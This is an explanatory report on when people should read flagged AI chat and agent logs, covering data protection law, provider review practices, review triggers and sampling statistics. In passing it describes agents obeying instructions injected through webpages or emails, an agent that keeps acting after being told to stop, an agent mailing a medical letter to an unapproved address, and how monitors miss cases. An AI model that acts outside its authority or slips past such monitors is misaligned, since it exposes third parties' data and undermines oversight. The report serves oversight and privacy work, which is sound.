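# Human review of flagged AI interactions, and the protection of personal data in the logs

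## What is logged, what a flag is, and who may read the record

Companies that run AI models keep logs, which are records of what people type into the models and what the models produce in reply. Many organisations that build those models into their own products keep logs too. The provider is the company that runs the model, the customer is the organisation that uses it in its own work or products, and the user is the person who talks to it. There are far more interactions than people could read, so software scans them and marks some as possibly needing examination. This mark is called a flag, and users and employees can set one too. Human review begins when a person opens some or all of a logged interaction to judge it.

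Reviewers who read too few conversations miss harm, but the more they read, the more they expose people who did nothing wrong. *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a June 2026 policy from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes attacks that become visible only across many requests, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one works. Microsoft lets some customers opt out of human review but warns them that it may then detect abuse less accurately. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which concerns chatbots as a source of emotional support, often described sharing things they would not tell another person, partly because the chat felt private, yet a human reviewer could read those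 things. Too much review harms ordinary users and the people they wrote about, who are mostly not the people harmed by undetected misuse.

### What the log holds

A chat log contains the messages in both directions, plus details such as the time and the account. It usually contains more than the user typed. Microsoft says its Foundry service processes prompts and generated content, uploaded files, stored message history, and text it fetches from a connected data store or a web address and adds to the prompt.

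An agent is a model that can use tools to plan and carry out a task. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, from an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, gives the example of emailing a colleague or completing a financial transaction. The agent's log therefore covers actions as well as words. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the model's part of the log includes prompts, outside material such as webpage content, the model's reasoning traces and planned actions, and its final actions and outputs. The log should also include timestamps, location data and identifiers for the user, the session and the model. *AudAgent* (2025), which presents a tool for checking agents against privacy policies, sorts the data into four flows: user to agent, agent to user, agent to third parties, and third parties to agent. Users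 can lose control of their data when it enters the agent, and again when the agent passes it to an outside service.

Whether the log keeps the content of these flows is a design choice. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still in development, advise software makers not to record instructions, inputs or outputs by default. The tool's name is a recommended field, while the arguments the agent passes to the tool and the result it returns are optional fields with a warning about sensitive information. A customer that keeps those defaults could learn from its log that the agent used an email tool, but not who received the message or what was in it. For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in separate storage with its own access rules and putting only a reference to it in the main log.

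When a system records content, it often stores the same text more than once. The input field holds the chat history that the model receives, so a document pasted into the first message will often recur in the record of every later call. Agents also create copies in the ordinary course of their work, by repeating what they have read and passing it on. *Soei* (2026) examines five months of one developer's coding-agent logs and reports 1,326 records with strings that look like passwords or access tokens, in 16 of 45 sessions. Of those records, 654 were the agents' own messages, 628 were tool arguments, and just 44 were human prompts. Only 208 of the matches were high-confidence, and one developer's logs may not be representative.

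Much of the data in a log concerns people who never used the system. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) examined ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through a browser extension, and found that other people's data was common in tasks involving friends, colleagues or clients. One user pasted an email exchange about a complaint over living conditions and asked what to do next. People who install such an extension may not be typical, so the study is better evidence of how this happens than of how often. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found personally identifiable information where it might not be expected, in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. Documents pasted in for translation are often by or about someone else. An agent that retrieves a customer file can also add names to the log that the user never typed.

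The largest recent count is in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026), which used complete ChatGPT histories from consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model labelled 34.5% of 1.24 million user messages as containing personal information. Half of the users had disclosed personal information within the first 14% of their history.

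### From the flag to deletion

According to Microsoft's account of abuse monitoring on its Azure service, the service logs each user's request. Classifiers score the prompt and the answer for harmful content, while another component looks for patterns in the customer's use over time. Either can lead to a flag. A flag means only that the record may deserve a second look.

The next step is automated review, in which software, often a language model, examines the flagged record before any person does. Microsoft samples flagged prompts and answers for this step and says the monitoring system does not store what passes through it. Some records go on to human review, for instance when the automated result is too uncertain. An authorised employee then reads the content and confirms or corrects the classification against written guidelines. The outcome is a finding, which may be that the flag was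 wrong. If Microsoft confirms abuse above a threshold, it emails the customer, who normally gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access. The last step is deletion. Anthropic, for example, automatically deletes the logs covered by its June 2026 policy after a set period, unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

At Anthropic, a flag can give reviewers access to a record they otherwise could not read, and it can suspend the record's automatic deletion. Anthropic also reserves the right to use flagged conversations from its consumer products to improve its internal safety models. A mistaken flag therefore somewhat reduces the user's privacy even if no one reviews the conversation.

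Providers say that nobody may read the record by default. Anthropic says its staff have no default access to the conversations it retains under that policy, but a small set of approved reviewers can get in through a controlled path that records every access. For its consumer plans, Anthropic says staff can read a conversation only if the user has agreed to share it as part of giving feedback, or if designated safety staff need it to enforce the usage policy. Microsoft says it restricts human review to authorised employees with a manager's approval, and that these reviewers are located in the European Economic Area when the customer's system runs there. Customers can read whatever they log themselves, subject to their own rules and the law. Microsoft also offers customers a list of users with a suspected pattern of abuse, built from the user information that customers send with their requests.

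### Misuse by a person, misbehaviour by the model

A flag can point at the person or at the machine, and a reviewer reads the record differently in each case.

In cases of suspected misuse, the reviewer wants to know what the person was trying to do and how hard they tried. One message rarely shows this, because a nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question about a dose, but repeated messages can help. Microsoft's scoring considers how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts, which try to get a model to drop its safeguards, raise the score.

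When the model is suspected of misbehaving, the main question is whether anyone entitled to do so asked for the action. The reviewer compares the customer's standing instructions and the user's request with the tool calls that followed, and also checks what the agent retrieved along the way, since a webpage or an email can carry instructions that the agent then obeys. The log may lack the information needed to settle the question. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history may show that a message was sent without showing which request authorised the recipient, which policy permitted the action, whether the message included private data, or who can retract it. The user in such a record may well be the injured party, so a reviewer who assumes from the outset that the user misused the system risks investigating the wrong party.

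The two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose an insurer's AI agent handles a million conversations a month and can send email. In one conversation, a user pastes a colleague's medical letter, and the agent sends it to an address nobody approved. The colleague has never used the agent and does not know that the conversation exists. The user may have meant to send the letter outside the company or mistyped something, or the agent may have chosen the address itself. A classifier that looks for violent or hateful text would probably not flag the exchange, because every sentence in it is polite.

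### Personal data

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart govern how such a record is handled. Six terms from the GDPR come up throughout the subject.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the insurer's log |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person | The name of the user who pasted the letter |
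| Special category data | Personal data that EU and UK law protect more strictly, such as data on health, religion, sexual life or political opinion | The colleague's diagnosis |
| Pseudonymisation | Replacing identifiers with codes that separately held information can trace back to the person | A user number in place of the name, with the key in another database |
| Anonymisation | Changing data so that no one can reasonably identify a person from them | The monthly total of emails the agent sent |
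| Controller | The party that decides why and how to use the data | The insurer, which chose to run the agent |
| Processor | The party that handles the data on the controller's behalf | The provider, when it stores conversations on the insurer's instructions |

Special category data are not rare in chat logs. In Zaman and Garimella's table of labelled messages, the rows for physical and mental health, religion, political views, ethnicity and citizenship, and sexual life and orientation add up to about 14%, which is equivalent to roughly one message in twenty across the whole collection. These rows match the legal categories only loosely (citizenship, for example, is not one of them), and an insurer's users probably mention their health more often than these volunteers did.

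The phrase "relating to" covers more than names and numbers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned comments that an EU agency collected from shareholders and creditors after the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed. The agency replaced their identities with codes and sent some of the comments to the firm Deloitte. The court held that an opinion relates to the person who expresses it, with no need to analyse the opinion's content, purpose or effects. By that reasoning, a complaint typed into a chatbot is information about its author, even when it mentions nobody.

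The Court of Justice of the European Union took a more flexible approach to pseudonymised (coded) data. Such data are not always personal data for every holder, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify the people behind the codes. But the controller's duty to inform people depends on whether it could identify them when it collected the data, so the insurer could not avoid that duty by coding its logs before giving them to someone else.

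EU governments now want to write something similar into the GDPR, but accounts of their text conflict. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a negotiating position of 21 October 2026 that keeps the definition of personal data and adds an article on pseudonymised data in line with the ruling. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which reports critics' objections, describes a narrower definition under which user IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the law. Neither version is in force. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), published in late November, says negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament adopts its own position. The dispute makes limited difference to the insurer's record, because a code in the account field hides little if the pasted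 letter still contains the patient's name.

Deleting the names doesn't make a conversation anonymous either. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users described their own demographics, then asked a language model to guess each user's country and gender from the rest. It scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender, where 1 is perfect. Country and gender are far from enough to identify someone, and the model mistook almost half of the women for men, but the remaining text clearly still held information about the people who wrote it.

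### Passwords, trade secrets and legal papers

Some of the most damaging content in a log may not be personal data. A password may belong to a machine and be dangerous because of what it gives access to. Trade secrets can appear in a customer's standing instructions or in pasted source code. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which assembled agent records for research on failures, warns that such records can expose proprietary logic as well as private information. Its data come from predefined tasks, not real users.

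Legally privileged documents, such as a lawyer's advice to a client, are those the law lets people withhold from an opponent or a court. Showing them to an outsider can sometimes put that protection at risk. eDiscovery Today's *Microsoft Employees Might Review* (2024) explained to a legal audience the terms under which provider staff could read flagged prompts. Microsoft accepts that some customers have no right to permit human review of their material, and lets eligible customers apply for monitoring without human review.

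Personal data can overlap with all of these, as when a privileged letter discusses an employee's illness, but the remedies differ. A tool that masks names will not hide a trade secret, and if a reviewer has seen a password, somebody has to change it even if it is later masked.

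## When a person should read a flagged interaction

Software can examine a flagged record without any employee learning what is in it, so an organisation needs a reason before it asks a person to read one. The common reasons are that the possible harm is severe, the automated review is inconclusive, a pattern runs across sessions or accounts, the behaviour is unfamiliar, an AI agent acted outside its authority, the user faces a serious consequence, or someone has complained or appealed.

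### The case for leaving the work to software

The main argument for automated review is privacy. If software examines a flagged conversation and clears it, no employee learns what the user wrote about an illness or a colleague. OpenAI now offers automated review to some business customers. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published on 19 August 2026, describes a system called Private Safety Processing for customers whose prompts and answers the company does not keep after processing a request. Software looks for patterns across a customer's related requests, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own systems.

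Anthropic followed with a similar plan, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* dates to 1 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, software will analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send its flags straight to the customer.

The privacy gain is only partial, because software still has to decrypt the text to analyse it. A mistaken alert can also still cause someone to lose access.

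The main objection is that nobody may notice the software's errors. A user who wrongly loses an account can complain, but a wrongly cleared record stays in the log until its deletion date. If one language model sets the flag and another checks it, both may miss the same problems, which would make the second check less useful than it seems.

Safeguards can also fail before any review begins. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant for internal use, that switched off both blocking and logging. Flagged traffic never reached review, so human reviewers couldn't have caught the problem by reading flags, and nobody could find that traffic later without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic measured the damage by running a model over every message that people had sent in the affected period. The episode is therefore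 better evidence for checking that flags arrive than for having people read more of them.

The providers' own statements offer stronger support for human reading. Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without it. Automated review may continue for customers who opt out of human review, and if it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may ask them to turn human review back on to reduce the risk of losing access. In announcing a product that takes its own staff out of the process, Anthropic also concedes that a person who looks at a flag "still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives". These statements carry some weight because both companies are describing a weakness in something they offer, though neither says how much accuracy is lost.

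It makes sense for software to screen almost every interaction first. A person should read an interaction when a mistake would have serious consequences, or when judging it depends on context that software handles badly.

### What the providers publish

Microsoft gives the fullest account of how a flagged interaction reaches a human reviewer. It takes a sample of flagged records and reviews the sample with an automated system. A Microsoft employee may read a record if the automated review does not reach a confidence threshold in a complex case, or if the automated system is unavailable. Because Microsoft samples first, some flagged records may get neither kind of review. Microsoft's page on abuse monitoring is undated. Microsoft added the automated step to its companion page on data handling in November 2024, and that page's change log ends on 3 October 2025.

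Google's practice depends on the model and the contract, according to an undated Google Cloud page that was online in November 2026. For most of Google's own models, Google may log a customer's prompts if classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigation, and authorised employees may then assess the flagged prompts. For the most capable outside models on its platform, including Claude Fable and GPT Astra, Google logs every prompt and answer. Software searches these logs, and employees may assess what it flags.

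Customers who signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement, rather than the standard online terms, are exempt by default from the logging for ordinary models and from human review for Google's own frontier models. Google's staff might therefore be allowed to read a suspicious prompt from one customer but not the same prompt from another.

Another undated policy, online in February 2026, covers developers who use the separate Gemini API. Under this policy, Google may flag a project for manual review if it "consistently exhibits suspicious activity", which suggests that one bad prompt is not enough. But the same policy also allows employees to assess any content that the safety filters flag.

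Under the policy that has applied to Anthropic's most capable models since 9 June 2026, an automated flag is one thing that can lead to human review. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a support page from the same month, makes automated review the default. Neither document explains which flags go on to a person. Under the September plan, the customer's own staff will do the human review. Anthropic intends to introduce it in phases from the autumn, and until it is ready, eligible customers can use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention.

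OpenAI describes more human reading than the other companies do, at least for ChatGPT. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026), trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation in context, including the surrounding messages and the person's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case for more detailed human review. OpenAI mentions no second automated review between the flag and the staff assessment. It also does not say how many flags there are, so it is hard to judge whether a person sees each one.

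OpenAI has different rules for business customers approved for zero retention or a similar arrangement, according to an undated page on API data that was online in November 2026. OpenAI can withdraw the arrangement for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, after telling the customer in writing. It may then keep and read content that its classifiers flag. Under another arrangement, it keeps encrypted content but rules out human review unless the law requires it. Under every arrangement, including zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that a person can review them.

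All four companies screen interactions with software first. They mostly limit human reading to flagged material or suspicious patterns, and they allow only authorised staff to do it. Microsoft and Google describe the reviewer's task in the same words, as confirming or correcting the classification.

Microsoft does not publish its confidence threshold or the share of flags it samples, and Google does not define "consistently". No company reports what fraction of flags a person reads or how often that person overrules the software. Companies have a fair reason to keep exact thresholds secret, since people could use them to avoid being flagged. That reason is much weaker for the share of flags read and how often reviewers overrule the software, because attackers could learn very little from figures that would be very informative to customers.

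These procedures mostly check for people who break the provider's rules, which leaves a larger gap for anyone who runs an agent. Microsoft checks whether a customer has violated its code of conduct, and Google does the same for its usage policies. The August and September announcements from OpenAI and Anthropic do cover agents that misbehave on their own, but both systems are new and still reaching customers. An organisation should not assume that its provider will notice when its agent sends a private document to the wrong place, so it needs its own triggers for human review.

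### Seven reasons to open the record

The more severe the possible harm, the less an organisation should rely on software for the final decision. Wrongly clearing a plan to hurt someone could lead to a death, which is far more harm than letting a spam message through. Threats are also hard to recognise from the words alone. OpenAI notes that a user may pose a credible danger without discussing the target, means and timing, and it uses mental health and behavioural experts to help assess difficult cases.

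Even for severe harms, having a person read a flagged interaction adds little if someone has already judged the same material. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 child safety reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such cases. Software that compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known images produced 12,614 of them. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images nobody has confirmed before, and human judgement matters far more for these. If software can stop an urgent danger, it should do so before anyone reads the interaction.

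Microsoft's most clearly stated trigger for human review is low confidence, which is sensible but limited. An automated review of the nurse's question about a dose may come out close to evenly split, while a person can often settle it from the earlier messages. But the trigger misses mistakes that the software makes with high confidence, so organisations also need to sample records that the software has cleared.

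A person can't settle an uncertain case if the log lacks the necessary fact. For instance, a log that follows OpenTelemetry's defaults may lack an email's recipient. An employee who reads the whole conversation may see somebody's private messages and still be unsure. It is better to fetch the mail server's record first, or ask the customer.

Software is initially better than human reviewers at finding patterns across sessions or accounts. No reviewer could notice that forty accounts sent parts of the same task over three weeks. Anthropic says the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over sessions and accounts, and some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. OpenAI also mentions people who coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research.

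A person needs to explain what the software has found. Forty accounts with similar prompts could be a criminal group, a class with the same homework or a company testing its own defences. The reviewer should start with a summary of the pattern and a few typical messages. Reading all forty histories would expose many innocent people's conversations, and the individual messages may look harmless. If the accounts belong to a test the organisation already knows about, nobody needs to read their messages.

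Unfamiliar behaviour is hard for software to detect because most detectors look for things that someone has already described. OpenAI uses blocklists and fingerprint matching, which work only on known material, and Microsoft's content classifiers score a fixed set of harm categories. Often, an employee will notice new behaviour because it seems odd, or a tool will mark records that look unlike the rest. Most of these records will be harmless, since a new customer or a new language also looks unusual. A person can work out what is happening and decide whether it matters.

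Once reviewers have described a behaviour and tested a detector for it, they learn very little from reading a twentieth example, and the organisation can handle that example like any other flag.

An agent may act outside its authority without anyone misusing it. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that continues to act after being told to stop. Software can deal with many of these cases by comparing each action with a written list of permissions. If the list allows five email addresses and the agent tries a sixth, no one has to judge whether the action was allowed. If the software blocks the message before it is sent, it is usually enough to count such attempts without a person reading the interaction, unless they keep happening.

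Review is harder when the permission is vague or the action has already taken effect. If a user writes "send this to the right department", for example, a reviewer has to decide what that instruction covered. Another language model can assess this, but it may misread the instruction in the same way the agent did, particularly if the two models are closely related.

Human review is justified when acting on a flag could have serious consequences for the user, even if the software is confident. An account may hold months of work, and a customer that loses access may have to shut down a product. OpenAI relies on both its system and trained reviewers to detect signs of acute distress in a teenager before it may notify the parents. A false alarm could do lasting damage to the family.

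Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, about 63,000 a day, and does not report how many of those bans followed human review. Many may have had nothing to do with what users wrote, since the company also bans accounts for use from unsupported regions. A reviewer would learn nothing useful from the conversations in those region cases. A person also does not need to read a conversation before a mild, reversible step such as a warning or a short limit on use, since a user who objects can ask for a review.

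Complaints and appeals bring in information that the first review lacked. A user may explain that an alarming passage came from a novel, or that the requests were part of authorised security work. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the same six months and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals. These reversals show that wrong bans happen in large numbers. The 11% is not the error rate for all bans, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, and Anthropic does not say whether people or software decided the appeals.

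When a user appeals, someone other than the person who made the original decision should read the record. If the account details already show that the ban was a mistake, the company can restore access without anyone reading it. People outside the conversation also need a way to complain, because someone whose letter a colleague pasted into a chatbot has no account from which to appeal.

### Where the law requires a person

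EU law does not require a person to read every flagged interaction. It does require human involvement in some narrower situations, and three provisions matter most.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. A controller that relies on consent or a contract must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, according to the text of the article reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses special category data such as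 health information.

A flag by itself is unlikely to count as a decision covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. Closing an account might, if the person depends on it for work or essential services. Article 22 protects individuals, so a company that loses its access cannot invoke it.

Having an employee click "confirm" may not be enough to avoid the rule on automated decisions. In its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right where a lender draws strongly on it. A misuse score that determines whether someone keeps an account raises a similar problem. British law is more explicit. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying it must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Review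 by someone who never opens the conversation is unlikely to meet that test.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 in the same package that would amend the definition of personal data. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in a position paper (2026) that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a compromise text circulating among EU governments in March appeared to drop the change. The package is not yet law, so the current Article 22 still applies.

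Article 22 protects the person an automated decision affects, usually the user, so it does little for third parties. If software wrongly clears a record that contains a colleague's medical letter, the article doesn't give the colleague a right to have a person read the record.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes being able to understand a system's limits, notice problems, avoid trusting its output too readily, and override or stop it. Logs can help with that, but the article does not require anyone to read a particular number of conversations.

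The duty also does not apply yet. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that EU governments confirmed a deal on 13 May 2026 to amend the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says the changes took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, 2 August 2028. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. An insurer's agent that sets health premiums would be covered, but one that only answers questions and sends emails probably would not.

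Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act is the most direct rule on appeals. Online platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and may not rely on automated means alone. The duty covers complaints about measures such as removing content or suspending an account, and most small companies are exempt. Under the Act, an online platform stores its users' content and makes it available to the public, which an ordinary private chat does not do. Anthropic says that certain features of Claude.ai fall within the Act, so qualified staff may have to supervise decisions on complaints about those features. The Act may not require this for complaints about private conversations on the same site.

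### Deciding whether to open the record

The table suggests a review time for each of the seven triggers, because the providers do not publish deadlines for human review. If several triggers apply, the most urgent time should apply. If none applies, no one reads the record unless the organisation selects it for a routine sample.

| Trigger | A person reads the record if | Nobody needs to read it if | When to read |
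|---|---|---|---|
| Severe possible harm | A wrong clearance could lead to injury, heavy loss or exposure of sensitive data | Someone has already judged identical material | At once, after software has stopped what it can |
| Unsure automated review | The log contains the context that the software could not interpret | The missing fact is outside the log | During the routine audit |
| Pattern across sessions or accounts | An innocent explanation is plausible and would change the response | The organisation already knows the cause, such as an authorised test | Once software has put the pattern together |
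| Unfamiliar behaviour | Nobody can yet say what is happening | A tested detector now covers it | Within days for the first few cases |
| Agent outside its authority | The action took effect, or the permission was unclear | Software blocked a plainly forbidden action and it has not recurred | The same day if the action took effect |
| Serious consequence for the user | The evidence is in the conversation | The grounds lie elsewhere, or the step is mild and reversible | Before the step, or straight after an emergency suspension |
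| Complaint or appeal | The dispute is about what the conversation meant | The organisation can already see that the complaint is justified | Before replying |

In the insurer's case, suppose a simple rule checks every outgoing email against a list of approved addresses and flags the one containing the medical letter. Automated review can confirm that the address was not on the list and that the email left the company, but it cannot reliably determine who chose the address.

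Two triggers clearly apply. The agent's action went outside its authority and took effect, and it exposed a colleague's health information. The exposure is more urgent, so a person should open the record at once. There is no sign yet of a pattern, and nobody has complained. The user has faced no consequences so far, but if the insurer considers disciplining the user or blocking the account, that would be another reason for a person to read the exchange first.

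The reviewer should begin with the user's request and the details of the email. The diagnosis in the letter doesn't help establish who chose the address, so the reviewer has no reason to read it at this stage. If the software had blocked the email before it was sent, the insurer could have recorded the attempt without anyone reading the conversation.

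## How many interactions to read

The amount of reading depends mostly on how rare the real cases are. Suppose that 100 of the insurer's million monthly conversations contain a real violation, whether by the user or by the agent. The share of interactions that are real cases is called the prevalence, and here it is 0.01%. A detector's recall is the share of real cases that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless interactions that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and it follows from the other three:

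precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ [(prevalence × recall) + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate]

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose the insurer's detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. It flags 90 of the 100 real cases and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. Of roughly 5,090 flags, 90 are correct, so precision is 1.8%. Reading them all at five minutes each takes 424 hours. If one reviewer can do 120 hours of careful reading a month, the insurer needs about three and a half reviewers, and they will read about 56 harmless conversations for every real case.

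The same detector would have a precision above 99% in a test where half the examples were harmful. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little unless the test had about the same prevalence as the customer's log. Improving recall until the detector caught all 100 cases would raise the insurer's precision to only 2%, whereas halving the false positive rate would nearly double precision and halve the reading.

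Long runs of harmless records may also make reviewers worse at noticing real violations. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who approved or rejected commands proposed by a coding agent. In each session, one request showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic ran the study to support a feature that replaces this kind of approval. The testers were also busy with coding tasks, so trained reviewers would probably do better. Still, the drop is a good reason to keep reading sessions short and to include some known violations to check whether reviewers catch them.

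### What automated review saves

Suppose that automated review examines the 5,090 flagged records before any person does, with a recall of 95%, a false positive rate of 5%, and errors that are independent of the detector's. It passes on 85 or 86 of the 90 real cases and about 250 of the harmless ones. That leaves people about 335 records to read, which takes about 28 hours, and about a quarter of them are real cases. But the insurer misses four or five real cases that the detector had caught.

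Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a working system of this type, which checks a coding agent's actions before they run. A model first applies a fast filter that stops anything doubtful, then reasons about the stopped actions. The second step cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions, but it raised the share of missed cases from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true final miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

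Those rates are per action, while the insurer counts conversations. If a conversation contained ten such actions with independent errors, a false positive rate of 0.4% per action would become 3.9% per conversation, or about 39,000 false flags a month.

The assumption that the detector and the language model make independent errors is a strong one. If the detector flags a murder scene in a novel, the language model may well flag it for the same reason. If automated review kept half of the detector's false alarms, people would have about 2,590 records to read, which would take 215 hours. In the worst case, it would keep all of the false alarms and save no reading.

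Shared errors on real cases have a different effect. Automated review can't recover the ten cases that the detector missed, because it never receives them. If both systems tend to miss the same difficult cases, automated review will lose fewer of the remaining 90 than it would if their errors were independent, because the detector has already missed the difficult ones. Shared errors do more damage when an organisation runs two detectors side by side and examines whatever either one flags. Detectors with recalls of 90% and 95% would together miss about one real case in 200 if their errors were independent, but one in 20 if their errors overlapped completely.

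Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. This measure doesn't show how often two models fail on the same question, which matters more for a yes-or-no flag. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. It reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

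Adding more models may not fix this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. Exams and forecasts are different from suspicious conversations, so the insurer should measure the overlap itself. It can have people read a random sample of flagged records before they see the automated result, then count the false alarms that automated review would have cleared.

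Letting automated review make final decisions also reduces the amount of reading, but then some of its mistakes go unseen. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested a system that screens requests to an AI agent's tools for hidden malicious instructions. A review model cut the share of requests sent to people from 68.5% to 38.6% by refusing many outright. The share of harmless requests refused without human review rose from 1.51% to 4.73%. Roughly 70% of the test requests were malicious, so wrong refusals would make up a far larger share of all refusals in a log like the insurer's, where almost everything is harmless.

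### Reading records that nobody flagged

Reading flagged records shows how many flags are wrong, but not how many real cases the detector missed. Someone has to read unflagged records to find those.

If reviewers read 3,000 random unflagged conversations and find no violation, the 95% upper bound on the true violation rate is about 0.1%. This estimate uses a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no violations in n records is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. The insurer has 994,910 unflagged conversations, so it could still have missed up to about 995 violations.

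A clean sample of 3,000 records can't show whether the detector missed ten cases, which would make recall 90%, or 995, which would make it about 8%. Lowering the upper bound to 100 missed cases would require reviewing about 30,000 records, which would take about 2,500 hours.

Reading these conversations is also a serious intrusion on privacy, because they gave no reason for suspicion. If about one message in twenty is sensitive, as Zaman and Garimella's figures suggest, 3,000 single-message conversations would contain about 150 sensitive messages, and real conversations are usually longer.

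A small random sample is still worth reading because it can reveal a large failure. If 1% of unflagged conversations broke the rules, a random sample of 300 would probably include at least one that did. That violation may be of a kind the detector's designers didn't think to test for.

Recall can also be much lower on new kinds of cases than on familiar ones. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested systems that screen web traffic, partly on a type of attack that the researchers had left out of the training data. A strong model caught 99% of these attacks when it examined all the traffic. When a cheap filter first chose which 20% the strong model would examine, the system caught only 19% with one filter and 79% with another. An insurer that saves money with a crude first filter could have the same problem and would not be able to detect it from the flagged records.

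Software can do much of this work. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presents Anthropic's tool for finding patterns across conversations without people reading them, and describes a check on the company's safety classifiers. A model scored each conversation in a random sample for how concerning it was, and the researchers compared the scores with the classifiers' flags for groups of similar conversations. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material and flagged only 31% of conversations in a group of unconstrained role-play. They also wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and questions about Dungeons & Dragons.

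The comparison treated the model's score as the truth, so it would miss any errors that the model and the classifiers shared. Tamkin and colleagues also say that the tool can't find an isolated rare case, however serious. For rare violations, the insurer can plant invented examples in a test copy of the log and count how many the detector flags. But planted examples may be easier to spot than real ones. Anthropic's coding-agent check missed 5.7% of invented attempts to leak data, compared with 17% of real cases of overstepping.

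### Random, stratified and risk-weighted samples

In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection. The results are easy to interpret, but reviewers find nothing in most of what they read. At a prevalence of 0.01%, 3,500 random conversations have about a 70% chance of containing no real case.

In stratified sampling, reviewers divide the log into groups and read a random sample from each, reading more where violations are more likely. They must then weight the results, because the number of conversations each record represents differs between groups. To estimate the total number of violations, they multiply each group's size by the share of violations in its sample, then add the results. In the table, which uses invented results, the insurer's reviewers read 3,500 records.

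| Group | Conversations | Records read | Violations found | Conversations each record stands for | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,090 | 500 | 9 | 10 | 92 |
| Not flagged, but close to the threshold | 45,000 | 1,500 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| All others | 949,910 | 1,500 | 0 | 633 | 0 |

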